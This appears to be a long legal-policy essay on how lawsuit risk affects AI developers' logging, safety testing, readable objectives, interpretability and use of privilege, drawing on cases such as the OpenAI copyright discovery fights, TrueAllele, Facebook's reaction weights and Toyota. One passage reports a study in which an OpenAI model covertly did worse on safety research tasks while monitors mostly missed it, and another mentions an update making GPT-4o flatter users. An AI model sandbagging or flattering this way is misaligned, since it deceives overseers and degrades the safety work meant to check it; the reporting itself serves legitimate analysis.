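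The publishers asked for 120 million conversations from ChatGPT's first two years. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, then proposed to search that sample and hand over only the conversations involving the publishers' work. National Law Review (2026) suggests that OpenAI had expected to control what the logs revealed. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. OpenAI (2025) took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who upheld the order in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

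Stein found the privacy argument weak partly because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. On that reasoning, routinely keeping logs makes them easier for an opponent to get. OpenAI delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, about a thousand per conversation, and Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI supplied a more readable version a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

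The collections of 78 million and 10 million logs that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce in March 2026 are more relevant to the incentive not to look. According to the publishers, OpenAI had assembled them for Project Giraffe, an internal effort to study how its models reproduced copyrighted text. The company also built a filter to block such text, and the logs date from before it was in use, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Much like the engineer in the chatbot story, OpenAI looked for a problem and built a filter against it, and its opponents then wanted the data from before the fix.

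The publishers have had less success getting the evaluations themselves. They asked Wang to make OpenAI produce any Project Giraffe evaluations it had run since the suits began, or at least list the ones it considered privileged. Wang refused but left them free to ask again.

Judges have ordered the disclosure of a single user's logs much faster. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. A San Francisco judge gave the company until 17 April, eight days after she sued, to send his chat logs to her lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

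| Record | What the judge decided |
|---|---|
| Messages and emails about training data (October 2025) | OpenAI must produce most of them |
| 20 million ChatGPT logs (November 2025) | OpenAI must produce all of them, without identifying details |
| 78 million and 10 million older logs (March 2026) | OpenAI must produce them, without identifying details |
| Brockman's journal (March 2026) | OpenAI must produce parts of it |
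| Chat logs of an alleged stalker (April 2026) | OpenAI must produce them within days |
| Three executives' depositions in Musk's suit (May 2026) | OpenAI must produce them |
| Evaluations run since the copyright suits began (2026) | OpenAI need not produce them for now |

Deleting logs has also created risks. The publishers say that OpenAI destroyed billions of conversations after the Times sued, and kept deleting them after Wang's order. The deleted conversations included more than a million of the 20 million that the two sides had selected for the sample. OpenAI replaced these with other conversations, and replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers also say that OpenAI claimed for two years that it could not search its logs, until its own witness contradicted this in April 2026.

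The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, and to tell the jury that the logs contained, or would have contained, substantial copying of their work. Under the federal rules, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic data was unfavourable to the party that lost it only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the data. The motion gives only the publishers' account. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment when they filed it, according to O'Brien and Noveck (2026), *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*.

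A developer that wants to hold fewer logs should therefore choose a short retention period before it expects a lawsuit, because after that, deleting logs may be riskier than keeping them. It is probably too late for OpenAI to do this, but a start-up that nobody has threatened to sue still can. However, early deletion also destroys logs that could help a developer improve its models or defend itself in court, as OpenAI hopes Adam Raine's logs will.

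### When challengers never see inside the system

The publishers could afford to fight for two years, through at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings, but most people who challenge an AI system cannot. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines disputes over DNA-analysis software, criminal sentencing, visas, insurance and copyright, and finds that access to evidence often determines whether a claim can go ahead.

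A challenger usually has to show why access to the system is necessary, but often cannot do so without already having access. Many cases stall or settle at this point, before trial. Cen and colleagues call this problem the "privatization of proof". Even a challenger who gets access may lack the experts and computing power to use it.

They found 24 proceedings in which the two sides fought over access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a DNA sample came from a particular person. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. In 2015, for example, a California appeal court turned down a criminal defendant's request partly because the request showed a good understanding of the program's published method. But a description of a method leaves out choices programmers make when they turn it into code, and those choices can change the result.

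In 2021, a New Jersey court ordered disclosure in *State v. Pickett*, a case involving the DNA analysis program TrueAllele. The court observed that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven published studies supporting the program. An earlier forced disclosure also helped the defence. A judge in another case had ordered the release of the code for a similar program, FST, and an audit found that it was written to leave out some of the DNA data, which could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty. FST's documentation did not reveal this, so the auditors could not have found it without the code.

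Other claims fail because the organisation says that people, not software, made the decision. In a Canadian visa case, the government described its software as a tool for displaying information to officers, and the court then treated the officers' working notes as irrelevant. The government had been deleting the software's spreadsheets every day.

Patients suing the insurer UnitedHealth got further. They say an algorithm overruled their physicians and denied them care. UnitedHealth replied that the algorithm was only a guide. But it had promised in its policies that physicians would make the decisions, so the patients could sue for breach of contract without first proving how the algorithm worked.

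Cen and colleagues report that when courts have forced disclosure, clear flaws in a system's behaviour or design have often led to settlements. Their evidence supports this for the cases they discuss, but it does not show how often a family suing a chatbot company would get its test results. The TrueAllele count covers one program, mostly in criminal cases, where the discovery rules are generally narrower. Source code is also harder to obtain than an email or a test report. Families often already have the conversations. Charbel Habib, whose fifteen-year-old son died in April 2026, said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

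If plaintiffs rarely obtain a company's internal records, the company might seem to have little reason to fear creating them. The $100m example suggests that this makes less difference than one would expect. Suppose that victims obtain the record of a known hazard in one case out of eight, the rate at which courts ordered access to TrueAllele's code, and otherwise do as well as if no record existed. Leaving a known hazard alone then has an expected cost of

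(1/8 × $140m) + (7/8 × $30m) = $43.75m

Fixing it costs $45m, so the company leaves it alone. The expected cost of testing is $1m + 0.2 × $43.75m, or $9.75m, compared with $10m when victims always obtain the record and $6m if the company doesn't test. Secrecy lowers the expected cost of testing by only $0.25m, and a company that tests no longer has enough reason to fix what it finds.

Cen and colleagues want judges to treat different kinds of access as partly interchangeable. A developer that objects to releasing its source code could instead offer its internal test results or let the plaintiff's expert run supervised tests. This would expose test results more often, but it would also let developers that had run tests use the results to bargain. A developer without any results might have to give access to the model itself.

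### What developers study and publish

Published research offers a partial test of the fear that AI companies will avoid studying their products' effects on people. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025, drawn from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The study used an OpenAI model to help sort the papers by topic, and searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses.

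The study found that the companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of the corporate papers dealt with the high-stakes post-release areas that the study tracked. These included persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and problems that had already led to lawsuits, such as copyright infringement and hallucinations, in which a model presents false information as fact.

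Strauss and colleagues mainly blame commercial incentives, since a company gains little from publicising research that might put customers off. They want companies to give outside researchers data on how people use AI products, but warn that disclosure may expose the companies to liability. They suggest that the law would probably have to protect companies that share the data.

Only 6% of the academic papers dealt with the same areas, compared with the companies' 4%, even though nobody sues a university over what ChatGPT says. Academics have a different obstacle, because the companies hold most of the data on real use. But such a small difference suggests that fear of lawsuits explains little of the companies' choices.

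The data also end in March 2025, too early to test the effect of the chatbot suits. The first wrongful-death suit against an AI company, over Character.AI, came in October 2024, and the Raines did not sue until August 2025. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. They also could not count research that companies kept to themselves, so a company that studied harm to its users and told nobody looks the same in their figures as one that never studied it.

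Some developers still publish findings that could hurt them. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The model completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks presented as research into making AI more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause. If the model later harmed a customer by covertly doing poor work, the customer's lawyers could use the report as evidence that OpenAI knew about the problem.

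OpenAI published this while it was defending dozens of lawsuits, so the fear of creating evidence does not always stop a company from publishing. One reason may be that a record of testing helps a company accused of carelessness. Results published before an injury are also more convincing than results its lawyers produce afterwards. Customers who let AI agents work on their code want to know how those agents fail. Regulators increasingly expect developers to disclose risks, and some laws now require it. Researchers may also leave or take their findings elsewhere if their employer suppresses those findings, as the researchers who went to Congress about Meta did.

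These reasons probably weigh more for some findings than for others. A model that underperforms in OpenAI's own research has not injured a member of the public, so reporting it carries less legal risk than reporting that ChatGPT made teenagers feel worse. Still, OpenAI has published some uncomfortable figures about its users. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With hundreds of millions of weekly users, that came to more than a million people. The estimate did not measure whether talking to ChatGPT had made them better or worse.

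## Whether a readable objective exposes a developer more than an opaque model

A company can avoid a bad test result by not running the test, but it still has to decide what its chatbot should aim for. That decision can be stored in a short file that a jury could read, or in billions of learned numbers that nobody can interpret. If the file creates more legal risk, the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason to build systems that even their own safety staff cannot inspect.

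### The same injury from two chatbots

Suppose a man tells a companion chatbot at two in the morning that he has hardly slept for a week and that his neighbours are spying on him. The chatbot agrees with him and keeps him talking until dawn. Two days later he jumps from a window to get away from the neighbours, breaks his back and sues.

In the readable version of this product, the chatbot drafts several replies and sends the one with the highest score:

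score = 0.7 × engagement + 0.1 × wellbeing + 0.2 × rating

The three inputs are predictions, each between 0 and 1, of how likely the user is to keep talking, how good the reply will be for him, and how highly he will rate it. The file's edit history shows that an employee changed the weights two weeks before the conversation, cutting wellbeing from 0.4 to 0.1 and raising engagement from 0.4 to 0.7. The company also kept the drafts.

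| Draft reply | Engagement | Wellbeing | Rating | Score with old weights | Score with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree that the neighbours are spying | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Urge him to sleep and call his sister | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The man's lawyers can prove the design choice from the file, because a named employee made it on a known date. The old weights are a safer alternative that the company had already built and used. The scores help prove causation, because they show that with the old weights the chatbot would have told him to get some sleep. Notice is harder to prove. The edit shows that somebody wanted wellbeing to count for less, but not that anybody expected users to get hurt. A comment beside the edit, or a test comparing the two sets of weights, could supply that evidence.

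The company has some good answers. Weighting engagement at 0.7 and wellbeing at 0.1 doesn't make engagement seven times as important, because the result also depends on how much the drafts differ. If one draft is better by 0.05 on engagement and another is better by 0.5 on wellbeing, the weighted advantages are 0.035 and 0.05, so the draft that is better for the user is chosen. The company can also say that the scores cover only one reply, that the user would have typed something else after a different reply, and that he was already ill.

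The same arithmetic might even clear the company of blame for the edit. If the chatbot had rated the safer reply at 0.5 for wellbeing instead of 0.9, that reply would have scored only 0.52 with the old weights, and the chatbot would have agreed with the man under either set of weights. The lawyers would then have to argue that the company had been careless in choosing the old weights too.

In the opaque version, a single network trained end to end writes the reply, and it started to behave this way after an update two weeks earlier. There is no 0.7 to show a jury, but the company still had to choose which conversations to train the network on and what kind of reply to reward, and the man's lawyers can ask for the records of those choices. Similarly, an OpenAI update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down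 ratings, and that it believed the update's changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

The previous version of the network can serve as the safer alternative if the company kept it. An expert could also use it to estimate causation by giving the logged conversation to each version 200 times, since a network's replies vary from run to run. Suppose the old version agrees with the delusion in 12 runs and the new one in 94. The chance that the update made the difference is then roughly

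(94 − 12) / 94 = 87%

A civil plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, so on this reasoning an update that more than doubles the rate is enough. Some courts use the same doubled-risk threshold in drug and chemical cases. But the expert needs access to both versions and the computing power to run them, and Cen and colleagues warn that a company may have updated or retired the model by the time anyone wants to examine it.

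Notice is the weakest part of the case against the developer of an opaque model, at least if nobody tested for the problem and no users complained. The developer can also say that nobody chose the behaviour. But Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended a dangerous release by saying it could not reduce the risk.

The readable objective therefore exposes the company more than an opaque model would, mostly because of the edit that lowered the weight on wellbeing. A dated decision to put engagement ahead of wellbeing looks like conscious disregard of a risk. If the weight had stayed at 0.4 or gone up, the file would probably help the company more than hurt it.

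### Stated objectives and discrimination

In "Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. A manager who turns down a woman for a job can give almost any reason afterwards, and may not know the real one. An employer that uses an algorithm has to specify what it predicts and which data it learns from. If the employer trains it to predict which applicants past managers would have rated highly, the algorithm may learn those managers' prejudices, and the training code will show that the employer used their ratings instead of, say, sales figures.

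Kleinberg and his co-authors distinguish the program that ranks the applicants from the program that trains it. Even if nobody can follow how the ranking works, an investigator can examine the choices made in training. The investigator can also change an applicant's details and see whether the score changes, which is impossible with a manager who has already made up his mind.

They count this as a point in favour of algorithms, as long as the law makes employers keep the necessary data and records. An employer that fears lawsuits might instead see this as a reason to leave hiring to managers. But an employer that chose a fair measure would gain from being able to prove that it did.

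Their argument reduces the difference between the two chatbots, because the opaque one was also trained with a written objective. But the argument fits a hiring algorithm better than a large language model. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it with several kinds of feedback, so a habit of agreeing with deluded users may not correspond to any single line of the training code.

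### Facebook's five-to-one weights

Facebook's news feed is an example of a partly readable objective. The software predicted how likely each user was to respond to a post in various ways, and engineers decided how much each kind of response should count. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on internal documents, reported that from 2017 an emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" counted as much as five likes. A reply to a post could count as much as 30 likes.

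The documents contain much of what a plaintiff would want. One employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation and toxic content. That year staff proposed cutting the value of several reactions, which one employee called an easier fix than trying to detect toxic comments. Facebook dropped the plan for a worldwide change at the last minute. The weights also undermined the company's 2017 statement to the news site Mashable that reactions counted only "a little more than likes".

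In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to one and a half likes, and that September it set "angry" to zero. Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Facebook therefore gave up little by making the fix, which helps explain why readable objectives are useful for safety but also makes the three-year delay harder to defend.

Readable weights did not mean that anyone understood the whole system. Facebook has said its software could use more than 10,000 signals to make predictions. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that a post's score had no upper limit. The average was a few hundred, but a few posts reached a billion. Even after Facebook halved the score of a post it considered harmful, the post could still appear at the top of the feed, and one employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

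People can also misread a weight. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* complained that the Post's headline singled out anger, although Facebook had given all five new emojis the same weight. A plaintiff's lawyer could be just as selective before a jury, and the company would have to explain its formula.

In *Ohio Public Employees Retirement System v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), investors sued Meta over its public statements, including a denial that Facebook "amplifies ideas you disagree with". They relied on newspaper articles about leaked research, which had found that posts expressing anger tended to score higher in Facebook's ranking system. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claims about the algorithm, though some claims on other subjects survived. The judge dismissed them because the investors had not said who wrote the research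 reports or what they contained, and because reports from 2017 to 2019 did not show that statements made in 2021 were false.

Securities fraud suits must meet stricter standards at the outset than injury suits, so a family suing a chatbot company would need less detail. Dates matter in both kinds of case. Facebook had set the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero about seven months before the first statement the investors challenged, so a full edit history would have helped Meta on that point.

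### Toyota's tangled code

A product's written code can also be very hard to read. In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma when she lost control of her 2005 Toyota Camry's throttle. The brakes did not stop the car. She pulled the parking brake, which left a 150-foot skid mark, but the car still hit an embankment. The crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz.

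NASA engineers had examined Toyota's software for the federal car-safety regulator in 2010 without finding a defect that would explain such crashes, but they had limited time and did not see all the code. People suing Toyota then hired Michael Barr, a software engineer, to look again, and his report ran to more than 800 pages. Barr says in his blog post *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) that his team found what NASA had been looking for, a software failure that could open the throttle without the car's safety systems reliably detecting it.

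Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a research firm highly critical of Toyota, describes Barr's review of Toyota's code. He spent more than 20 months reading it in a guarded room where nobody could take paper in or out. He counted 81,514 violations of a voluntary set of industry coding rules. He concluded that the crash probably happened because one software task, which controlled the throttle and many of the failsafes, stopped running. Toyota had never checked the code of a second processor, which monitored the main one.

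Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, testified that the software had more than 10,000 global variables, which are values that any part of a program can change. The academic standard is zero. Barr also read the jury an internal document from October 2007 in which a Toyota programmer called the engine software "spaghetti-like".

In October 2013 the jury awarded $3m in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard". Toyota settled within hours, before the jurors could decide on punitive damages.

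According to Barr, this was the first jury to hear about defects in Toyota's software, and the first to find against the company over unintended acceleration. That suggests access to the code mattered a great deal, though Barr was a paid expert for the winning side. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Graham Esdale, partly credited the skid marks, which showed that Bookout had been braking.

Bookout's case shows that tangled code gives a company little protection once an expert sees it. Barr and Koopman argued that writing such code was itself careless, since nobody can properly test code that complicated. Lawyers could make the same argument against a developer that releases a network it does not understand. But the comparison is imperfect, because Toyota had declined to follow its industry's rules for writing clear code. The AI industry has no rule against neural networks, and a developer can point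 out that all its competitors use them.

A federal judge also refused to let Toyota benefit from the lack of a recorded fault. Ida St. John, 83, was hurt when her Camry crashed in Georgia in 2009. Toyota argued that her side had to identify a specific defect. According to Midpage's summary of the ruling, *In re Toyota Motor Corp*, the court disagreed because Georgia law doesn't require a plaintiff to name one precise defect if the evidence shows a malfunction and the product cannot record its own failures. Claims Journal (2013) reports that Judge James Selna sent the design-defect and failure-to-warn claims to trial but threw out the negligence claim. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot whose developer kept no logs, at least in states that treat chatbots as products.

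### When researchers learn to read part of a network

A neural network is harder to read than Toyota's code, but researchers can now read parts of one. Interpretability research tries to link patterns of activity inside a network to concepts or behaviours that people recognise. In 2024, for example, Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in its Claude 3 Sonnet model linked to sycophantic praise. When they strengthened it, the model flattered users extravagantly.

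Most outside auditors of AI systems have only been able to send prompts and read the replies. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that an auditor who can examine the weights and activations can find rare failures more reliably and study their causes. By training the model a little further, the auditor can also uncover harmful abilities that do not appear in ordinary use. Casper and colleagues add that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its internal reasoning is biased.

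Suppose the company with the opaque chatbot has an interpretability team. A month before the man's injury, the team reports that it has found a pattern that becomes active when the chatbot endorses a delusion, and that a planned update will make the pattern stronger. The report gives the man's lawyers the proof of notice they lacked. If the team also found that damping the pattern made the chatbot less likely to endorse delusions, the report describes a safer alternative too. The report would hurt the company more than the 0.1 in the readable version, because it identifies a danger rather than just revealing a low priority.

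The company could reply that such findings are tentative. Researchers choose the labels for the patterns they find, and a pattern linked to delusions in the laboratory may not explain what the chatbot said to a particular user. Weakening the pattern might also make the chatbot worse at other things. These objections are reasonable today, but a company that used the method to monitor its own products would have trouble calling it unreliable in court.

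A developer that fears lawsuits has the same reason to avoid interpretability research as to avoid testing. It can't avoid the risk entirely, because a plaintiff's expert with access to the weights could do the research instead. Skipping interpretability checks could also count against the developer once such checks become standard practice.

### When the behaviour is enough

An injured person may not need to look inside the product. Under the rule of res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury can infer carelessness from the kind of accident that ordinarily happens because somebody was careless. Many states have a similar rule for products, which treats a clear malfunction as evidence of a defect. Ramakrishnan wants courts to create a malfunction doctrine for negligence claims against AI developers. It would let a plaintiff who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed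 way take the question of carelessness to the jury without an expert or internal documents.

Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it. They could add behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety, or use that as the definition instead. Either definition would cover a chatbot that encourages suicide or confirms the delusions of an obviously psychotic user. He reasons that when a model behaves this badly, the developer probably either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew about the danger and released the model anyway. In a stronger version of the doctrine, the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful.

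The man who jumped from the window could use the malfunction doctrine against either chatbot. An opaque model would then put the company at a disadvantage, because the company would need test results and design records to persuade the jury that it had taken care. In the $100m example, the company started to test once its chance of having to pay damages if it had no record rose above 0.5, and a malfunction doctrine might raise the chance above that level.

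Courts have not yet adopted the proposal. Even if they did, the plaintiff would still have to prove causation, though courts often make that easier. When a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, many courts presume that the injured person would have followed a proper warning. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor fell overboard, and the crew noticed he was missing more than five hours after he was last seen. The captain did not turn back. A federal appeals court ordered the shipowner to pay full damages, although nobody could show that a search would have saved the sailor.

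*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) is even closer to the problem of missing records. A father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required. No one saw what happened. California's supreme court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A court could reason the same way about a developer whose failure to monitor its chatbot left nobody able to explain what went wrong.

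Ramakrishnan says that judges can be this flexible because juries usually decide carelessness and causation in a single verdict. He also argues that opaque models will not defeat negligence law. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin had argued that disputes over the control software of self-driving cars would be too technical and costly for courts. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already judge careless people without understanding how their brains work, and can judge a company by its policies and release decisions. He is probably right, but a company can also keep poor records of its policies and decisions.

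### Where opacity still protects

The malfunction doctrine would cover only egregious behaviour. A chatbot that keeps a teenager talking for an hour longer than is good for her has not malfunctioned in Ramakrishnan's sense, because it may be doing what the company wanted. Her parents would need evidence of what the company wanted, such as the 0.7 weight on engagement, to win their case. Opacity therefore protects a developer most against claims of gradual harm, like those the states brought against Meta.

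Courts have also allowed organisations to rely on systems that the people affected could not examine. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court upheld the use of COMPAS, a program that estimates an offender's risk of reoffending, in a man's sentencing. He could check his answers to its questionnaire and challenge the score, but he could not see how the program had calculated it. The court required a written warning with future scores, and the warning had to mention that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population. Cen and colleagues point out that the man still could not find out whether the program's weaknesses had affected his own score.

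Secrecy, rather than opacity, protected COMPAS and the DNA program TrueAllele, since their developers could read the code. A developer could try to keep a one-page file of weights secret too, but it would struggle to convince a judge that handing it over under a protective order was a heavy burden. It would have much more to object to in a request for a whole network and the computers to run it.

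Whether a company gains from a readable objective depends largely on the cost of fixing a problem. In the $100m example, the fix cost $40m, so testing had an expected cost of $10m and not testing only $6m. Suppose that with a readable objective the company can fix the hazard for $5m by changing a weight. Testing then has an expected cost of $1m + 0.2 × ($5m + $5m), or $3m, so the company is better off with a product it can read and test.

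But changing the weight may also lose the company customers. Facebook was lucky that its users were just as active after it stopped counting angry reactions. A companion chatbot that tells people to go to bed at two in the morning will probably be used less. If lost customers bring the cost of the fix back up to $40m, testing costs $10m again. Suppose too that a jury is more likely to find the company careless if it sees the weights, and that this raises the company's chance of paying without a test from 0.3 to 0.5. Not testing then also costs $10m, while an opaque product that the company never tests still costs only $6m.

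There seems to be no public record of an AI developer choosing an opaque design for legal reasons. Ramakrishnan's closest example, the developer that publishes its weights, is hypothetical. The lack of a public record is only weak evidence that no developer has made this choice, because one that did so on its lawyers' advice would have little reason to record it elsewhere. Developers also have a commercial reason to train large networks, which hold a conversation far better than any system of hand-written rules. The legal incentive is more likely to affect smaller decisions, such as whether to put a separate scoring rule on top of the network or to record why somebody changed a weight.

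## Attorney-client privilege over safety research

A company that fears what a safety test might find can ask its lawyers to run the test. If attorney-client privilege kept the results out of evidence, the company could learn about a danger without creating proof that it knew. Companies that have suffered data breaches have tried this for years. Meta has used the privilege differently, to withhold messages in which researchers repeated its lawyers' advice about their work on teenagers.

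### Putting lawyers in charge of a test

Suppose the maker of the companion chatbot wants to repeat the engineer's 400 conversations in secret. Its general counsel hires an outside law firm, which hires a testing company. All three sign a contract under which the testers take instructions from the law firm and help it give legal advice. The testers report only to the law firm, which sends a memo to the general counsel and a few executives.

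The privilege can extend to the testers because lawyers often need an expert to understand a client's problem. In *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 tax case, a federal appeals court held that a client could speak to his lawyer in front of an accountant without losing the privilege. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes how lawyers use the same idea to protect the work of firms that investigate hacking. CrowdStrike, one of these firms, reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

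A separate rule, work-product protection, covers material that a company, its lawyers or their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. The material need not contain legal advice, and the company can usually show it to a friendly outsider without losing the protection. But a judge can order disclosure if the other side has a substantial need for the material and cannot get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. The rule also gives little protection to records of a test done before launch, when a lawsuit is only a possibility.

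### What the privilege leaves exposed

In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege protects a client's communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts. The family in the chatbot story could not read the engineer's message to the general counsel, but their lawyers could still ask the engineer under oath how often the chatbot had encouraged self-harm.

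Attorney-client privilege does not cover work that a company does for business reasons, even if a lawyer supervises it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California has explained that when a communication has several purposes, federal courts in California ask whether the primary one was legal advice. The court in *In re Uber Technologies, Inc* cited a stricter version of this test, which denies the privilege to anything the company would have written for business reasons alone. Under that version, a developer that tests every model before launch could hardly claim that it tested the latest one to get legal advice.

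Companies have sought broader protection. According to its page on *In re Express Scripts* (2025), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged a federal appeals court to hold that the privilege covered compliance audits prepared by a company's own lawyers during internal investigations. The court declined to intervene.

Marking a document "privileged" does not prove that it is. Zuckerberg put the word in the subject line of his 2021 email about Meta's research, and New Mexico obtained the email anyway. In a case over a data breach at the insurer Dominion Dental, the judge thought the company had added "under the direction of Counsel" to its investigators' contract to shield their work from disclosure, since the work itself had hardly changed. According to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*, lawyers suing Meta complained of a "culture of privilege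 abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv". In September 2026 a federal judge ordered Meta to review its privilege claims on 300 documents again.

A company can also lose the privilege by showing a privileged report to an outsider, and some courts have suggested that showing it to employees who don't need the legal advice can have the same effect. This could make it risky to share a safety test report with the engineers who could fix the problem, because they may not need the legal advice. Courts disagree about whether a company that gives a report to a regulator can still withhold it from private plaintiffs.

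A company that uses privileged material in its own defence may have to disclose more of it. In the federal antitrust case against Google, the government accused the company of failing to preserve chat messages. Google responded by citing the notices it had sent telling employees to keep evidence. According to the law firm Sidley's summary of the 2023 ruling, the judge agreed that the notices were privileged but ordered Google to produce portions of them because it had relied on them.

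The same rule would make it hard for an AI developer to disclose only its favorable test results. If it ran ten tests through its lawyers, waived the privilege for the two that went well and told the jury it had tested thoroughly, a judge would probably order it to hand over any of the other eight that covered the same subject.

### Capital One's report on its own breach

In 2019 a hacker stole the personal data of 100 million customers of Capital One, an American bank. The day after discovering the theft, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. Together they hired Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, to investigate at Debevoise's direction. After several months Mandiant wrote a report on how the hacker got in, which defences failed and what the bank should change. It sent the report to Debevoise, which passed it to the bank's legal department, its board and some of its technical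 staff.

When customers sued Capital One over a breach that exposed the data of 100 million people, the bank argued that its report on the breach was protected as work product. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over. Capital One clearly expected lawsuits, but the court also asked whether litigation was the "driving force" behind the report, and whether the bank would have commissioned something similar without the prospect of a lawsuit. The bank needed to know how the breach happened whether or not anyone sued.

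Other facts also counted against Capital One. It had hired Mandiant in 2015 to respond to any future breach, and the new contract described virtually identical services. It first paid Mandiant from a budget for "business critical" expenses. Dozens of technical employees received the report, and the court took this as a sign that the bank wanted it for more than legal advice.

A company that takes more care can protect a report from disclosure. In 2017 a federal judge in California protected a Mandiant report on a breach at Experian, a credit-reporting company. Mandiant had sent the full report to Experian's outside lawyers. The company's own response team saw only a redacted version, so the people responsible for preventing another breach knew less about this one.

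Tests that a company runs before anything has gone wrong are even harder to protect, and they are the closest parallel to an AI developer's safety evaluations. After a 2015 breach, the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold its 2013 and 2014 technology audits. The court called the audits normal business functions and held that putting lawyers in charge of them did not make them privileged. The restaurant chain Arby's succeeded with a narrower claim. Its lawyer had hired a consultant solely to help decide whether the company was meeting the security rules for card payments, and a court held that their communications were privileged.

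### What lawyers told the investigators

To find out how companies respond to these rules, Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. All 23 of the lawyers said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report on a breach, and about half said they normally told investigators not to. Schwarcz and colleagues found that the Capital One ruling had encouraged this practice, particularly when the investigation showed that the client's security had been poor.

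Lawyers restricted investigations in other ways too. They often told investigators not to recommend improvements, because a judge might take recommendations as a sign that the work had a business purpose. They limited investigators' direct contact with the client's staff, and insisted on hiring investigators who knew little about the client's network. They also refused to give written findings to insurers, regulators and the police. One investigator remembered reporting to an in-house lawyer who specialised in property and did not understand the security rules for card payments.

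An oral report protects a company even if the privilege fails, because there is no document for a judge to release. But the engineers have nothing to consult a year later, when the people who heard the report may have left. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that these habits make it harder for companies to learn from breaches. Their interviews support that, though the researchers acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is. They also did not measure whether companies without a written report suffered more breaches later.

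More encouragingly for AI safety, they also found little evidence that worries about confidentiality much affected security work before a breach, although courts rarely protect such work. Companies evidently kept testing their defences without the privilege. One likely reason is that patching a hole in a network usually costs far less than cleaning up after a breach. An AI developer might likewise keep testing when it expects to find something cheap to fix, but not when the fix would make people use its product less.

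### The District of Columbia order

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer-protection law. Four of the documents Meta handed over appeared to contain legal advice. The District's lawyers pointed this out, and Meta took the documents back. The District then asked Judge Yvonne Williams to rule that they were not privileged.

The documents were messages Meta researchers sent each other between November 2022 and July 2023, repeating what lawyers had told them. Two were about advice to remove parts of a study that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators might use those parts. Another described the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health. The last was about changes to a presentation for executives on the harmful content teenagers saw.

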